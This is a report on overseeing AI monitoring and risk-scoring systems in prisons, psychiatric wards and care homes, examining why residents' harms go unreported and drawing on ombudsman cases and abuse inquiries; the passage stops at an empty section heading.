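# Overseeing AI Used on People Who Cannot Leave or Complain

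## People who cannot leave or complain, and the AI used on them

Prisons, psychiatric hospitals, care homes and residential schools use AI on the people who live in them. Software transcribes prisoners' phone calls and searches the text, scores prisoners by risk, monitors psychiatric patients in their bedrooms, and alerts care staff when a resident may be about to fall. The institution chooses and runs these systems. The data comes from residents' voices, faces and movements, but residents seldom have a say in the choice, and many cannot refuse, move elsewhere or make a complaint that anyone acts on. Makers of most products learn about faults largely because users complain, return the product or sue. People overseeing AI in these institutions get far less of that information.

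One patient who complained, called Miss B by England's health ombudsman, was an inpatient at Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), a public body that runs mental health wards. Staff monitored her with Oxevision, a bedroom camera system that also estimates pulse and breathing and sends staff alerts. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reported that the ombudsman upheld part of her complaint in spring 2026. The trust had not sought Miss B's consent, had told her too little about the technology, had not turned the camera off when she asked, and had kept too few records to explain how it was using the system in her care. The ombudsman found that the monitoring had worsened her anxiety and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925.

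If Miss B had kept quiet, an outsider reading the ward's paperwork would have found little, since poor records were one of the failings. Oxevision does not count frightened patients either. LIO Health, the company behind it, told Williamson in reply that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 episodes of self-harm on EPUT's wards. Those are serious events, though a flag alone does not show what would have happened without it. Software can log an alert as it happens, but a patient's distress is recorded only if the patient speaks and somebody writes it down.

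### What makes an institution closed

A closed institution is a place whose residents are not allowed to leave when they wish, or in practice cannot. The idea comes from both sociology and human rights law, and the two versions differ slightly.

In *Asylums*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1961) described "total institutions", where people sleep, work and spend their free time in one place, under one authority and on a timetable set by officials. They do so in the company of many others, all of whom the staff treat alike. Most adults do these things in different places, with different people and under different authorities. Goffman sorted total institutions into five rough groups. Homes for the aged belong with institutions for people thought to be incapable and harmless, mental hospitals with those for people thought to be unintentionally dangerous, jails with those that protect the public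 from deliberate harm, and boarding schools with those set up for some practical task. Monasteries and convents make up most of the fifth group. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, caution that this is an ideal type, which probably fits no real institution exactly. They point out that no institution is ever completely closed, because inspectors, visitors, students and workmen cross the boundary and carry stories with them.

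Goffman's definition describes how life runs inside a total institution. It does not settle who cannot leave, because a monk and a ship's officer may both live in one that they chose and can give up. The legal test in the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT), a UN treaty that opens places of detention to independent visitors, does settle this. The treaty covers public and private custodial settings that a person "is not permitted to leave at will" by order of an authority. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, the UN experts who make visits under the treaty, explains how it reads those words in *General comment No. 1 (2024) on article 4 of the Optional Protocol* (2024). It asks whether people are free to go, whatever the institution calls itself, and it counts a person who has the right to leave but cannot use it for physical, medical, economic or other reasons.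 Its examples include prisons, psychiatric institutions and social care homes, and it adds that special boarding schools may qualify. Not all governments accept so wide a reading, and the Subcommittee reports that some national laws let visiting bodies into a place only if a court or an official has ordered people to be there.

Under the Subcommittee's test, the same care home can be closed for one resident and open for another. A woman who walks to the shops every morning can leave, but her neighbour with dementia, who lives behind a keypad door, cannot. A man who has no other home and no money to find one may also be unable to leave.

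### The systems, and who buys them

A vendor makes or supplies an AI system, an operator (the prison service, hospital trust or care home) runs it, and the subject is the person the operator uses it on. The table lists the main uses.

| Setting | What the AI does | Who buys it | Who operates it | Who is subject to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Call monitoring: transcribes phone calls and flags words or phrases | Prison service or local jail, sometimes through its telephone contractor | Security and investigation staff | Prisoners and the people they call |
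| Prison | Risk classification: scores the chance of reoffending or misconduct | Prison service, which may build the tool itself | Staff who decide on security level, programmes or release | Prisoners |
| Psychiatric ward | Video monitoring: bedroom camera with alerts and vital signs | Hospital trust | Nurses and support workers | Patients |
| Care home | Fall detection: camera or sensor that raises an alert | The company, charity or council that runs the home | Care staff | Residents, and anyone else in the room |
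| Care home | Pain detection: reads facial expression for signs of pain | The same | Care staff | Residents who cannot describe their pain |
| Residential school | Video or sound monitoring of bedrooms and shared rooms | The school's owner or governing body | Care and teaching staff | Pupils |

Nobody in the last column of the table appears in the third. Oxevision is a fairly large-scale example of this pattern. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* describes a for-profit company selling the system to the National Health Service. NSUN, a network led by users of mental health services, wants the system withdrawn. In June 2026, Williamson put current use at around 40% of NHS trusts' mental health inpatient services. A few months later, Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* gave a figure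 of half of England's mental health trusts, which includes any trust that has ever used it.

The operator also shapes what the product does. Hat Porter, of the patient-led campaign Stop Oxevision, told the public inquiry into deaths of mental health patients in Essex that each trust can choose which alerts to enable (Lampard Inquiry, *14 May 2025 Transcript*, 2025). Porter believed that some wards for older adults had an extra alert for a patient at the edge of the bed, as a precaution against falls. Harm can therefore come from a setting that one hospital chose, and a vendor who hears of no trouble elsewhere has learned little about that ward.

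### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how a firm or other organisation finds out that it is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, sales fall and managers look for the reason. Exit takes little effort when there is somewhere else to go, but it gives managers almost no detail. Voice takes more effort and gives managers more information. Being able to leave also strengthens a complaint, because managers tend to listen harder to someone who could go elsewhere.

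By definition, people in a closed institution cannot choose to leave. Even when a patient goes home, the AI vendor loses no business, because its customer is the hospital and the contract continues. Correcting problems with the AI then depends on complaints, which are weak because the people making them cannot threaten to leave.

Patients who cannot leave the ward have one limited form of exit left, which is to refuse the system. In *A private spy on the ward*, Hunt describes a detained patient, Eliza, who read the ward's short description of Oxevision and told staff that she did not consent to the filming. They seemed baffled, and told her that she could not opt out and that they did not need her consent. At EPUT, the clinical team used to decide. EPUT said in a freedom of information response that staff could disable the camera in a room if the team agreed, but then had to note the decision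 in the patient's record, review the care plan and file an incident report.

EPUT has since changed its rule. The camera now stays off until the patient gives informed consent, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) describes another trust that took a similar position, but made an exception for seclusion rooms, where staff confine a patient alone, and for units that assess people in crisis. The patients least able to leave the room therefore could not refuse the monitoring either. A real right to refuse protects the patient and can also inform the hospital. If two-thirds of a ward refused and staff kept count, the hospital would learn something it could not have learned from its complaints file.

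### Four obstacles to voice

A resident harmed by an AI system may be unable to communicate, not know the system exists, fear punishment, or speak up and not be believed.

Inability to communicate is the most complete of these obstacles. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Redbridge (22 010 576)* concerns Mr F, a care home resident who cannot talk. Assessors found that he lacked the capacity to make decisions about his care, though he can signal consent to some choices. His father had installed an ordinary camera, without AI, in his bedroom after some of Mr F's belongings, including expensive communication equipment, went missing or broke in 2013. Institutions usually deal with this obstacle through a proxy, who reports or decides on the subject's behalf, and Mr F's father acts for him. The father may have been right about the camera, but if it had troubled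 his son, the person best placed to notice and object would have been the father himself. Death is the extreme case, and there too relatives speak for the subject. Stop Oxevision writes that the Lampard Inquiry exists because bereaved families campaigned for it.

Outsiders find it harder to notice when people don't know about the system, because those people look much like people who don't mind it. Porter told the Lampard Inquiry that staff had told some patients the device was not a camera, and that the literature used terms such as "optical sensor". Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) reports that EPUT admitted staff had relied on assuming patients' "implicit consent". It is hard to see how patients could consent to a camera, even implicitly, if they thought it was something else.

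A patient may know about the device and still not know about its errors. According to Porter, the software cannot tell one person from another, so if a patient is in the bathroom and a nurse walks into the bedroom and out again, the display might show the room as empty. The patient would not know this had happened. Porter cautioned that the campaign had pieced its knowledge together from outside, and had found the vendor far from open about how the technology works. Risk scores in prisons raise the same problem, since a prisoner can see which wing he lives on but not the score that put him there.

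People can fear punishment even when nobody makes a dramatic threat. Jones and Fowles, summarising Goffman, describe control through rewards and penalties that look petty from outside but matter a great deal to people who have little else. Resistance counts as non-cooperation, and staff may use it as a reason to detain somebody longer. In New Zealand, the Office of the Ombudsman's *Serious failures at adult intellectual disability inpatient ward in Dunedin* (2026) reports that inspectors saw staff reward "good" behaviour with access to dental treatment or the use of a toilet. Anyone thinking of complaining about those staff would have had to consider the risk of losing such access.

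People who do complain may still not be believed. Goffman called one form of this "looping", in which staff treat an inmate's defense of himself as proof of guilt. A patient who objected to the camera in her bedroom told Novara Media that staff treated her as "unreasonably difficult" and did not respond to what the camera was doing to her. For psychiatric patients, an accurate description of hospital equipment can also sound like a symptom, as when a woman tells a visitor that something on the wall watches her sleep and measures her breath.

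The main obstacle varies with the setting, and ranking the obstacles is partly guesswork based on who lives there and what the staff control. In care homes it is probably inability to communicate, because so many residents have dementia, and a resident who was upset at night may not remember it by morning. On psychiatric wards most patients can talk, and disbelief is a bigger obstacle, followed closely by ignorance where staff have described the equipment vaguely. Prisoners can usually speak and write, so reprisal is a greater obstacle for them. A prisoner who wants to tell his family about call monitoring also has to do it on the monitored phone. Prisoners are likely to know least about how the software treats them. The obstacles vary most within residential schools. A pupil with a severe disability may face the same barrier as Mr F, while a twelve-year-old who can talk well may not know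 that there is anything to report, having never lived under any other arrangement.

The obstacles also compound, because a complaint has to get past all four, as Miss B's did. If half of all harmed residents got past each obstacle (an invented figure), independently of the others, one in sixteen would be heard. Removing one obstacle entirely, say by putting a clear notice on every bedroom wall, would raise that only to one in eight. Real obstacles are not independent, since someone whom staff already disbelieve has more reason to be afraid. The arithmetic is therefore only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a lack of complaints should give an operator little reassurance.

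### Bodies that wait for complaints and bodies that visit

Several kinds of outsider exist to make up for weak voice, and they differ in whether somebody has to call on them first.

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints and recommends remedies; in American long-term care the title also covers people who visit residents and represent them. An advocate is a person independent of the institution who helps a resident speak, or speaks for one who cannot. An inspectorate is a public body that visits institutions and reports on them, even when no one has complained. A lay monitor is a trained member of the public with a right to visit an institution and talk to its residents. Countries that have joined OPCAT must also have a national preventive mechanism, an independent body that visits places of detention, and they often give the job to an existing inspectorate or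 ombudsman.

Offices that share the title of ombudsman can do different work. The English health ombudsman, who ruled for Miss B, makes final decisions on complaints that the NHS has not resolved, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Missed opportunities*. New Zealand's ombudsman also inspects under OPCAT, and its inspectors visited the Dunedin ward in that role for four days in March 2026. They found a person whom staff had kept secluded in a bedroom for around 18 months, with no access to the outdoors and, the Office of the Ombudsman reported, almost no meaningful human contact.

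## Why harm goes unreported: the theory

The inspectors in Dunedin did not have to wait for a complaint. Where nobody visits, several things must happen before anyone corrects harm from an AI system, and some cases are lost at each step. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to the AI and report it. Somebody at the institution must then record the report, and the record must reach a person who can change the system.

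### The reporting chain

The theory comes from the sociology of law and long predates institutions' use of AI. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) describes how an injury becomes a dispute through "naming, blaming, claiming". The injured person perceives the experience as an injury, holds someone responsible and asks for a remedy. Kritzer treats the stages of a lawsuit as barriers, starting with a "recognition barrier", and notes that an agent may recognise the injury on the injured person's behalf. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* (Fitzgerald and Dickins, 1981) points out that many injuries nobody perceives "have no hope of being recorded", however good the research.

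AI makes the blaming stage harder. A prisoner who is refused a place on a training course may blame the officer who told him, even though a risk score determined the outcome. A care home resident whose fall set off no alert has no reason to think of the sensor.

The table follows 1,000 harms through a weak chain and a stronger one. The rates are invented. Each rate is the share of harms reaching a step that get past it.

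| Step | Weak chain: rate | Harms left | Stronger chain: rate | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | 0.5 | 500 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Someone traces it to the AI | 0.3 | 150 | 0.7 | 560 |
| Someone reports it | 0.2 | 30 | 0.5 | 280 |
| The institution records it | 0.7 | 21 | 0.9 | 252 |
| It reaches someone who can change the system | 0.5 | about 10 | 0.8 | about 200 |

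The weak chain produces ten reports from about a thousand harms, and the stronger chain produces ten from about fifty, so a manager who receives ten reports cannot tell from the number alone how many harms residents suffered.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the institution with the weak chain builds a perfect complaints procedure, so that residents report every harm they have traced to the AI, staff record every report, and every record reaches the right office. The total rises from 10 to 150, because residents never traced the other 850 harms to the AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a system with the same limit. People who interact with an AI system report when they believe it has harmed them, and an evaluator pools the reports to see how the system behaves. This has an advantage for a chatbot, because users run into problems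 that no tester thought to look for. But people can only send such a report after they have noticed the harm and blamed the system, and in a closed institution those are two of the steps most likely to fail.

Part of such a chain has been measured in ordinary American hospitals. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, first identified harm among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals about it. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had failed to capture 49% of the events in any reporting or surveillance system, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had captured them. Often the staff had seen what happened but did not consider it harm. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half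 Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports this for 46% of the missed events.

More events were lost at later stages. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals investigated few of the events they had captured and made improvements after even fewer. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. None of these figures concerns AI. Reporting AI harm would also require tracing the event to the software, so if anything, even more events should go unreported.

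### How complaint counts can rank places wrongly

Complaint counts understate harm, and because the share of harm that gets reported varies between institutions, they can also rank institutions in the wrong order. Suppose an AI system causes 100 harms in one invented care home, where residents report 2% of them, and 20 harms in another, where residents report 20%. The first home produces 2 complaints and the second produces 4, so a regulator who counts complaints would send inspectors to the second home, which has a fifth of the harm. The order reverses whenever the less harmful home has the higher reporting rate and the rates differ by a larger factor than the harm does. Here, reporting rates differ by a factor of ten and harm by a factor of five. A tenfold gap in reporting seems possible if most residents of one home have advanced dementia and most residents of the other write their own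 letters.

Better statistics can fix this only under certain conditions. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied the same problem in city residents' reports of issues such as damaged street trees. In their model, incidents of a given type occur at a rate Λ. Reports about each incident then arrive at random at a rate λ, so the average wait for the first report is 1/λ. Because unreported incidents don't appear in the data, many incidents with a low λ can produce the same list of reported incidents as few incidents with a high λ. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two apart from that list alone.

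Liu and colleagues solve this by using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a fallen tree exists, and repeat reports of it show how readily people there report. To estimate λ, they divide the number of repeat reports by the total time during which repeats could have come in. Suppose 30 trees each lie in the street for 10 days after the first report and draw 60 repeat reports in total (invented figures). Then λ is 60 divided by 300, or 0.2 a day, and a tree goes unreported for five days on average. Using data from New York, they found that people in downtown Manhattan reported similar incidents at three times the rate of people in Queens.

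Closed institutions seldom produce duplicate reports, because a patient frightened by a bedroom camera is usually the only person in the room, whereas dozens of people walk past a fallen tree. Cities can also combine complaints with inspections. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes later work by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that combined 9.6 million public reports with 1 million inspection ratings, which are sparser but do not depend on who complains. Care home inspectors could in principle supply such ratings if they examined the AI.

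The ranking error already occurs in American nursing homes, where it arises from reports that staff must file, so residents' silence is only part of the problem. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared a year of hospital bills with the assessments that homes submit to the government. The bills showed 42,236 falls that seriously injured a resident and led to a hospital stay, and the homes had left out 18,369 of them. The government publishes each home's fall rate online for families choosing a home. Homes with the lowest published rates had omitted almost two-thirds of these falls, compared with about one-third for homes with the highest rates. One home with the top rating of five stars had reported 3 of its 13 falls and had a published rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

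Some of this pattern is built in, because a home that omits falls lowers its published rate, so families reading the website see it among the best. It is less clear whose falls get left out. Homes omitted 54% of falls among residents who had been there for 100 days or less, but only 27% among those who had stayed longer. If helplessness alone determined which falls were omitted, one would expect the higher rate among longer-stay residents. HHS OIG did not establish why homes failed to report. Its method relied on the hospital bills that serious falls produce, so it could not detect a harm that produces no bill, such as a camera keeping a resident awake.

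### The vendor answers to the buyer

Even a report that leaves the ward may never reach the software vendor. If false alerts keep waking the night nurse, she can tell her manager, and the manager can tell the vendor that the hospital will look for another supplier. The same alerts may wake the patient, who has no contract to cancel. The vendor therefore has good commercial reasons to fix what annoys staff. It may do so by raising the alert threshold, which makes nights quieter for everyone but also means that more falls go undetected.

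This argument has limits, because operators and residents want many of the same things from a monitoring system. Both want it to catch a fall or a suicide attempt. A death can bring the hospital an inquest, a claim for damages and bad publicity, so on those points the operator, as the vendor's customer, presses for what the resident also wants. Their interests differ over privacy, sleep and restrictive practices, where the operator saves staff time and the resident is harmed. Complaints about those harms matter most to the design of the product, but the vendor has the least reason to look for them.

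The closest figures are for operators. HHS OIG found that for-profit nursing homes failed to report 45% of serious falls, nonprofit homes 39% and government-owned homes 33%. Reported falls lower a home's public score, so money may well be part of the reason. But the three groups probably differ in other ways too, and government-owned homes omitted a third of serious falls even though they have no shareholders. A vendor is in a similar position when a rival could quote its error rate to the next customer.

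The people who design a reporting system partly determine who may report harm, and to whom. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the choices involved in designing any system for reporting AI incidents: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. If only the hospital may report and only the vendor receives the reports, the system includes no one but the buyer and seller of the AI.

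### Learning from what staff do

Vendors can also retrain their systems on operators' data, which creates a separate problem. When a fall detector raises an alert, a carer either goes to the room or dismisses it. If the vendor labels attended alerts as real and dismissed ones as false, the system learns to predict what carers will do rather than whether someone has fallen.

Suppose two residents each get out of bed unsafely ten times in a month, and the system raises an alert every time. Carers attend nine of the alerts for the first resident but only four for the second, who is known for wandering at night. After retraining on these responses, the system estimates a 40% chance that an alert for the second resident is real. The vendor has set the cut-off at 50%, so the system stops raising those alerts. By the vendor's measure this is a clear success, because the share of alerts that carers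 attend rises from 65% (13 of 20) to 90% (9 of 10). But the second resident goes from four visits a month to none. The mistake will not correct itself, because alerts that are never raised produce no responses to learn from.

The example is invented, but the events in it are ordinary. A carer may dismiss an alert because the corridor is long and two other bells are ringing, and the system learns what is convenient for staff. Or the carer may honestly misjudge what counts as harm, as hospital staff did with many of the events that HHS OIG traced, and the system learns to repeat the mistake. Liu and colleagues point to the same flaw in predictive policing, where arrest data may reflect past police habits as much as crime. The nursing homes' own assessments left out 55% of serious falls among residents under 65 and 38% among those over 85, so software trained on them would probably underrate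 the danger to younger residents.

Staff responses have some value as data, because many alerts are false and the carer who goes to look is often the only person who knows. A vendor could keep that information and limit the damage from wrong dismissals by checking a sample of dismissed alerts against a record the carer did not write.

### Not being believed

A resident may notice a harm, correctly identify the machine that caused it, and report it, only to be disbelieved. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice when the listener gives the speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, often unconscious, against a group the speaker belongs to. In one of Fricker's examples, a white police officer stops a black driver, asks whether the car is his, and disbelieves his true answer.

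Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) argue in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to epistemic injustice. As a medical student in Munich, Crichton met a young man on an acute ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader at the time. The consultant treated the claim as a grandiose delusion, and so as evidence of psychosis, but it later turned out to be true. Staff may also conclude from one false belief that none of a patient's beliefs are credible. They may assume that a person with dementia has severe and general damage, but people with mild or moderate dementia are often much better informants than others suppose, especially if the conversation stays in the present. A visitor who wants a resident's opinion of a bedroom sensor might therefore do better to ask while they are both looking at it than to ask about last night.

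Crichton and colleagues argue that health professionals learn to trust "hard" evidence such as scans over the "soft" evidence of what a patient tells them, and that the people who can read the hard evidence gain credibility too. They point out that scans also need a good deal of interpretation. Staff probably trust an AI monitoring log over a patient in the same way. If a patient says that nobody came when she called, and the log shows movement in her room at that hour, staff will tend to believe the log, even if the software cannot tell a nurse from the patient.

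Richard Lakeman's case comes closer to a controlled comparison because his expertise stayed the same. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* recounts how Lakeman, a mental health professional, had a period of mental distress and found that colleagues took what he said about his reactions to a psychiatric drug less seriously than they had taken his word before. Like most of the evidence in this field, this is one person's account of his own treatment.

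Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, mainly object that the field's central claims are hypotheses that later authors repeat as facts. They found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in psychiatry or the rest of medicine. They also doubt some of the field's examples. In one well-known example, a woman tells the doctor stitching her after childbirth that it really hurts, and he replies that he has nearly finished. He may have ignored her, or he may have judged that injecting an anaesthetic would hurt more than one last stitch. An outsider cannot tell which, and Nielsen and colleagues object that nobody has given a criterion for deciding.

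Kious, Lewis and Kim raised a more practical objection in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* (2023). Radoilska and Foreman, in *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry* (2023), summarise it as the claim that the concept of epistemic injustice adds little to existing professional standards and would lead to worse care. Ian Kidd and colleagues replied on the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project blog (2023) that patients still report that nobody listens to them, despite those standards.

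Much of this dispute doesn't affect the reporting chain, because a true report is lost whether a nurse doubts it for sensible reasons or dismisses it out of prejudice. Nobody knows how often staff discount true reports, which is what matters here. The remedy, though, depends on who is right. Training might reduce prejudice, but a nurse with sensible doubts needs some way to check the claim, such as a plain list of what the device on the wall records. Disbelief can also keep patients from reporting at all. Crichton and colleagues note that patients who know psychiatric services grow reluctant to mention symptoms that might get them detained or medicated. A patient who suspects that the sensor misreads her breathing may decide not to say so.

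### When other people speak up

Residents complain more than all this might suggest, and other people can complain too. In *Inside the Pyramid of Disputes*, Calavita and Jenness (2013) interviewed a random sample of 120 men in three California prisons and found that 74.2% had filed at least one formal grievance, although 70.5% of those asked agreed that officers retaliate against people who do. Calavita and Jenness attribute the filing to the prison setting, which runs on written rules. Every prisoner receives a copy, and the men quoted the rules to explain why they had filed.

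Disrespect from staff was among the problems the men mentioned most, yet fewer than 8% of the 217 grievances they described concerned staff, the subject they thought most dangerous to complain about. The most common subject was missing or damaged property, at 19.4%. Prisoners can easily notice a lost watch and complain about it fairly safely, but they would have trouble noticing a wrong risk score and probably wouldn't know of any rule that covers it. The men's willingness to complain is good evidence against the theory that prisoners generally stay silent, but it gives much less reason to expect complaints about AI.

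The best objection to this argument is that families, staff whistleblowers, lawyers and journalists speak up for residents who cannot. Sometimes they do. Crichton and colleagues describe a young man whom a hospital had detained although he had agreed to stay. Ward staff told a tribunal that they could not trust him to remain. His community nurse told it that he had gone into hospital voluntarily several times, and the tribunal ended the detention. She could help because she worked outside the ward, had known him before his admission and could speak at a hearing.

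Families are often the first to see that something has changed, but some residents have no family, or none nearby. Relatives can see bruises but not a risk score or a dismissed alert, and they mostly visit by day, while much of the monitoring happens at night. They may also have asked for the camera, as Mr F's father did in Redbridge, or fear that their mother will lose her place if they complain.

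Staff know the most about how a system behaves from day to day, but they can report only what they recognise as harm. A carer whose shift the system has made easier has little reason to question it. If the system also records how quickly carers respond, reporting its failures may expose their own. A confidential survey might reveal some of what goes unreported.

A lawyer needs a client, who usually must first notice an injury and find someone to blame. In the United States, a prisoner must also exhaust the internal grievance procedure before suing, so lawyers tend to get involved late. Of the 217 grievances in Calavita and Jenness's interviews, 11 went to court. Damages for small harms spread over many residents, such as a month of broken sleep, are unlikely to cover the cost of a case.

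Journalists can reach the public without any of these procedures, and they have exposed abuse that way before. But they need a source, and usually an identifiable victim and an event that readers will understand. Thousands of slightly wrong scores give them little to report until someone discovers the errors.

In the invented weak chain, outsiders who doubled the reporting rate would raise the number of harms reaching a decision-maker from about 10 to 21. They would do more good by noticing harm that the resident missed, as relatives sometimes do. But this help is unevenly spread. A resident without family is also less likely to have anyone who will find a lawyer or call a newspaper. A home where attentive relatives visit often may receive far more complaints than one where nobody visits, and a regulator who ranks homes by complaints will inspect the wrong one first.

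## Inquiries into past abuse and how it escaped notice

Inquiries into past abuse mostly find that residents, relatives or staff did tell somebody in authority, sometimes years before anyone acted, and that their reports got lost afterwards. None of the abuse described here depended on AI, but it happened in the kinds of institution that now use AI. The investigators could often read internal files and follow a warning from one office to the next.

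### Two English hospitals

Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities and autism. It opened in December 2006 with 24 beds and charged an average of £3,500 a week per patient. In 2011 a BBC reporter took a job there as a support worker and secretly filmed for five weeks. The film showed staff tormenting and assaulting patients, wrestling them to the floor and using water as a punishment. The BBC broadcast it on 31 May, and the hospital closed within a month. The UK Government's *Winterbourne View* records 11 criminal convictions.

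The local safeguarding board, which coordinates the protection of vulnerable adults, then commissioned a review. In that review, *Winterbourne View Hospital*, Flynn (2012) counted the hospital's contacts with outside bodies from January 2008 to May 2011. The local council received 40 safeguarding alerts, which are reports that somebody may be abusing or neglecting an adult at risk. The police had 29 contacts with the hospital. Patients went to accident and emergency departments 78 times, mostly for epileptic seizures, injuries or self-harm. These add up to 147 contacts, or between three and four a month, although some incidents may be counted more than once.

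No single body saw all 147. The council treated each alert as a separate case. Emergency doctors had no system that showed them a patient's earlier visits, and the NHS bodies that paid for places had no reliable way of hearing about the alerts. The police later accepted that they might have relied too much on what the hospital told them. Staff were reported to have hurt patients in nine incidents. Eight involved physical restraint, which staff could present as part of the job. The ninth was an assault that another staff member witnessed, and it led to the only prosecution before the film.

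A charge nurse also tried to raise the alarm on 11 October 2010, when he emailed the acting manager about aggressive colleagues and delays in getting emergency treatment for a patient with cuts to the arm. The council received the email on 28 October and passed it to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's regulator of health and social care, on 29 November. The CQC did not contact him because it assumed the hospital's owner or the council was doing so. The council believed the acting manager was dealing with his concerns.

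Patients had complained too. Flynn describes a man called Tom, who told his family about abuse he had suffered and seen. They told the manager, who replied that Tom would say "anything" to go home. Staff dismissed other patients' allegations in the same way, or attributed them to mental incapacity or illness. Nearly every patient in a locked hospital has a reason to want to leave, so a manager who reasons this way can dismiss almost any complaint. The hospital also controlled access to advocates, and over time it stopped letting relatives onto the wards.

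The written policies at Winterbourne View Hospital were impressive, and checks against the regulator's standards did not uncover the extent of the abuse. Margaret Flynn, who led the review of the case, recommended that regulators treat such hospitals as high-risk services and inspect them often, thoroughly and without notice.

In May 2019 the BBC broadcast another undercover film, from Whorlton Hall, a 17-bed hospital in County Durham for people with learning disabilities and autism. It showed staff mocking, threatening and restraining patients. Eight years had passed since Winterbourne View, after which the regulator had inspected 150 learning disability services.

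Official agencies visited Whorlton Hall at least 100 times in the year before the abuse came to light, or about twice a week, according to a news story that News Sniffer archived. In 2015, the regulator's inspectors had drafted a report that rated the hospital "requires improvement", but the regulator never published it. The regulator inspected again in 2016 and rated the hospital "good" in 2017. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation, a charity for people with severe learning disabilities and their families, says that the lead inspector from 2015 was among those who raised concerns before the film.

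CQC announced that David Noble, whom it had asked to review its handling of those concerns, found that it had been wrong not to publish the draft. However, the draft may not have been a missed report of abuse. CQC's chief executive told Brentwood Live that Noble had also concluded that there was no evidence in 2015 that staff were abusing patients. Either the abuse started later or the inspectors could not see it, and rereading the draft would not show which. If CQC had published it, families and the NHS bodies paying for places would at least have known that inspectors were worried.

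The psychologist Glynis Murphy reviewed the work of the regulator, CQC, at Whorlton Hall from 2015 to 2019. According to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's summary, Murphy concluded in March 2020 that inspectors might have been able to detect the abuse by holding long interviews with patients and families, using CCTV, and tracing short-term staff who had since left. Tracing former staff is a particularly good idea, since they have seen the night shifts and no longer depend on the manager for work. HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker* adds more surprise visits to these methods. A second report, which CQC also published, in December 2020, looked at international research on how abuse in such services comes to light.

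### Oakden

Oakden was a state-run facility in South Australia for older people with mental illness or severe dementia. In February 2016 it sent a resident to an emergency department with heavy bruising on his hip, which nobody could satisfactorily explain. In June his family reported this to the Principal Community Visitor, an official whose visitors inspect mental health services and speak up for patients. In December, ten months after staff found the bruise, the family met the chief executive of the regional health network, who asked the state's chief psychiatrist to investigate.

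In *The Oakden Report*, Groves, Thomson and colleagues (2017) found injuries recorded in all of the first ten residents' files they opened. Staff had left some residents lying on the floor in distress because the staff did not think helping was urgent, and had recorded this as "floor time". The practice appeared in notes as early as 2010. One resident received ten times the intended midday dose of an antipsychotic for three days in a row. Standards of care looked much the same in files from 2005 and 2016.

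Staff had recorded much of this. In 2016 they logged 411 falls, 139 medication incidents and 3,115 incidents of restraint or seclusion, or more than eight of the latter a day. Managers were supposed to review each incident, but they pasted the same comment into hundreds of restraint and seclusion entries, and in dozens of them misspelled the resident's name in the same way. Only two of the 139 medication entries included any agreed action to prevent a repeat. The log was also incomplete. Groves and colleagues heard of a tenfold insulin overdose that nobody had entered, and of residents whom staff shut alone in part of the building without reporting it as seclusion.

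Records could also contradict each other. In July 2016 the daily notes on one resident described agitation, repeated restraint and a weight loss of 6.7 kg. The weekly clinical review on 12 July recorded that the resident was "eating and drinking well" and that treatment should continue unchanged. The resident fell that day and again the next. Software that measured residents' condition by the weekly review would have counted this case as a success.

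Groves and colleagues report that Oakden failed 25 of the 44 national aged care standards in December 2007, which brought sanctions, and an outside review in February 2008 described its weaknesses in detail. Oakden passed all 44 standards in 2010, but 13 of the review's findings still held in 2017, including that nobody systematically used data on falls and medication errors. Over the years the facility had become better at producing the documents accreditors wanted and at preparing staff for their questions, but care had not improved.

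InDaily's *Oakden ICAC report* (2018) recounts that South Australia's anti-corruption commissioner found the minister had done very little after reading the community visitor's warning in 2016. The commissioner's own account, ICAC's *Oakden* (2018), lists findings against five people and the health network. The Oakden facility closed in 2017. In *Public Statement* (2018), Lander, the commissioner, wrote that ministers and chief executives "should have known what was going on but did not".

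### FCI Dublin

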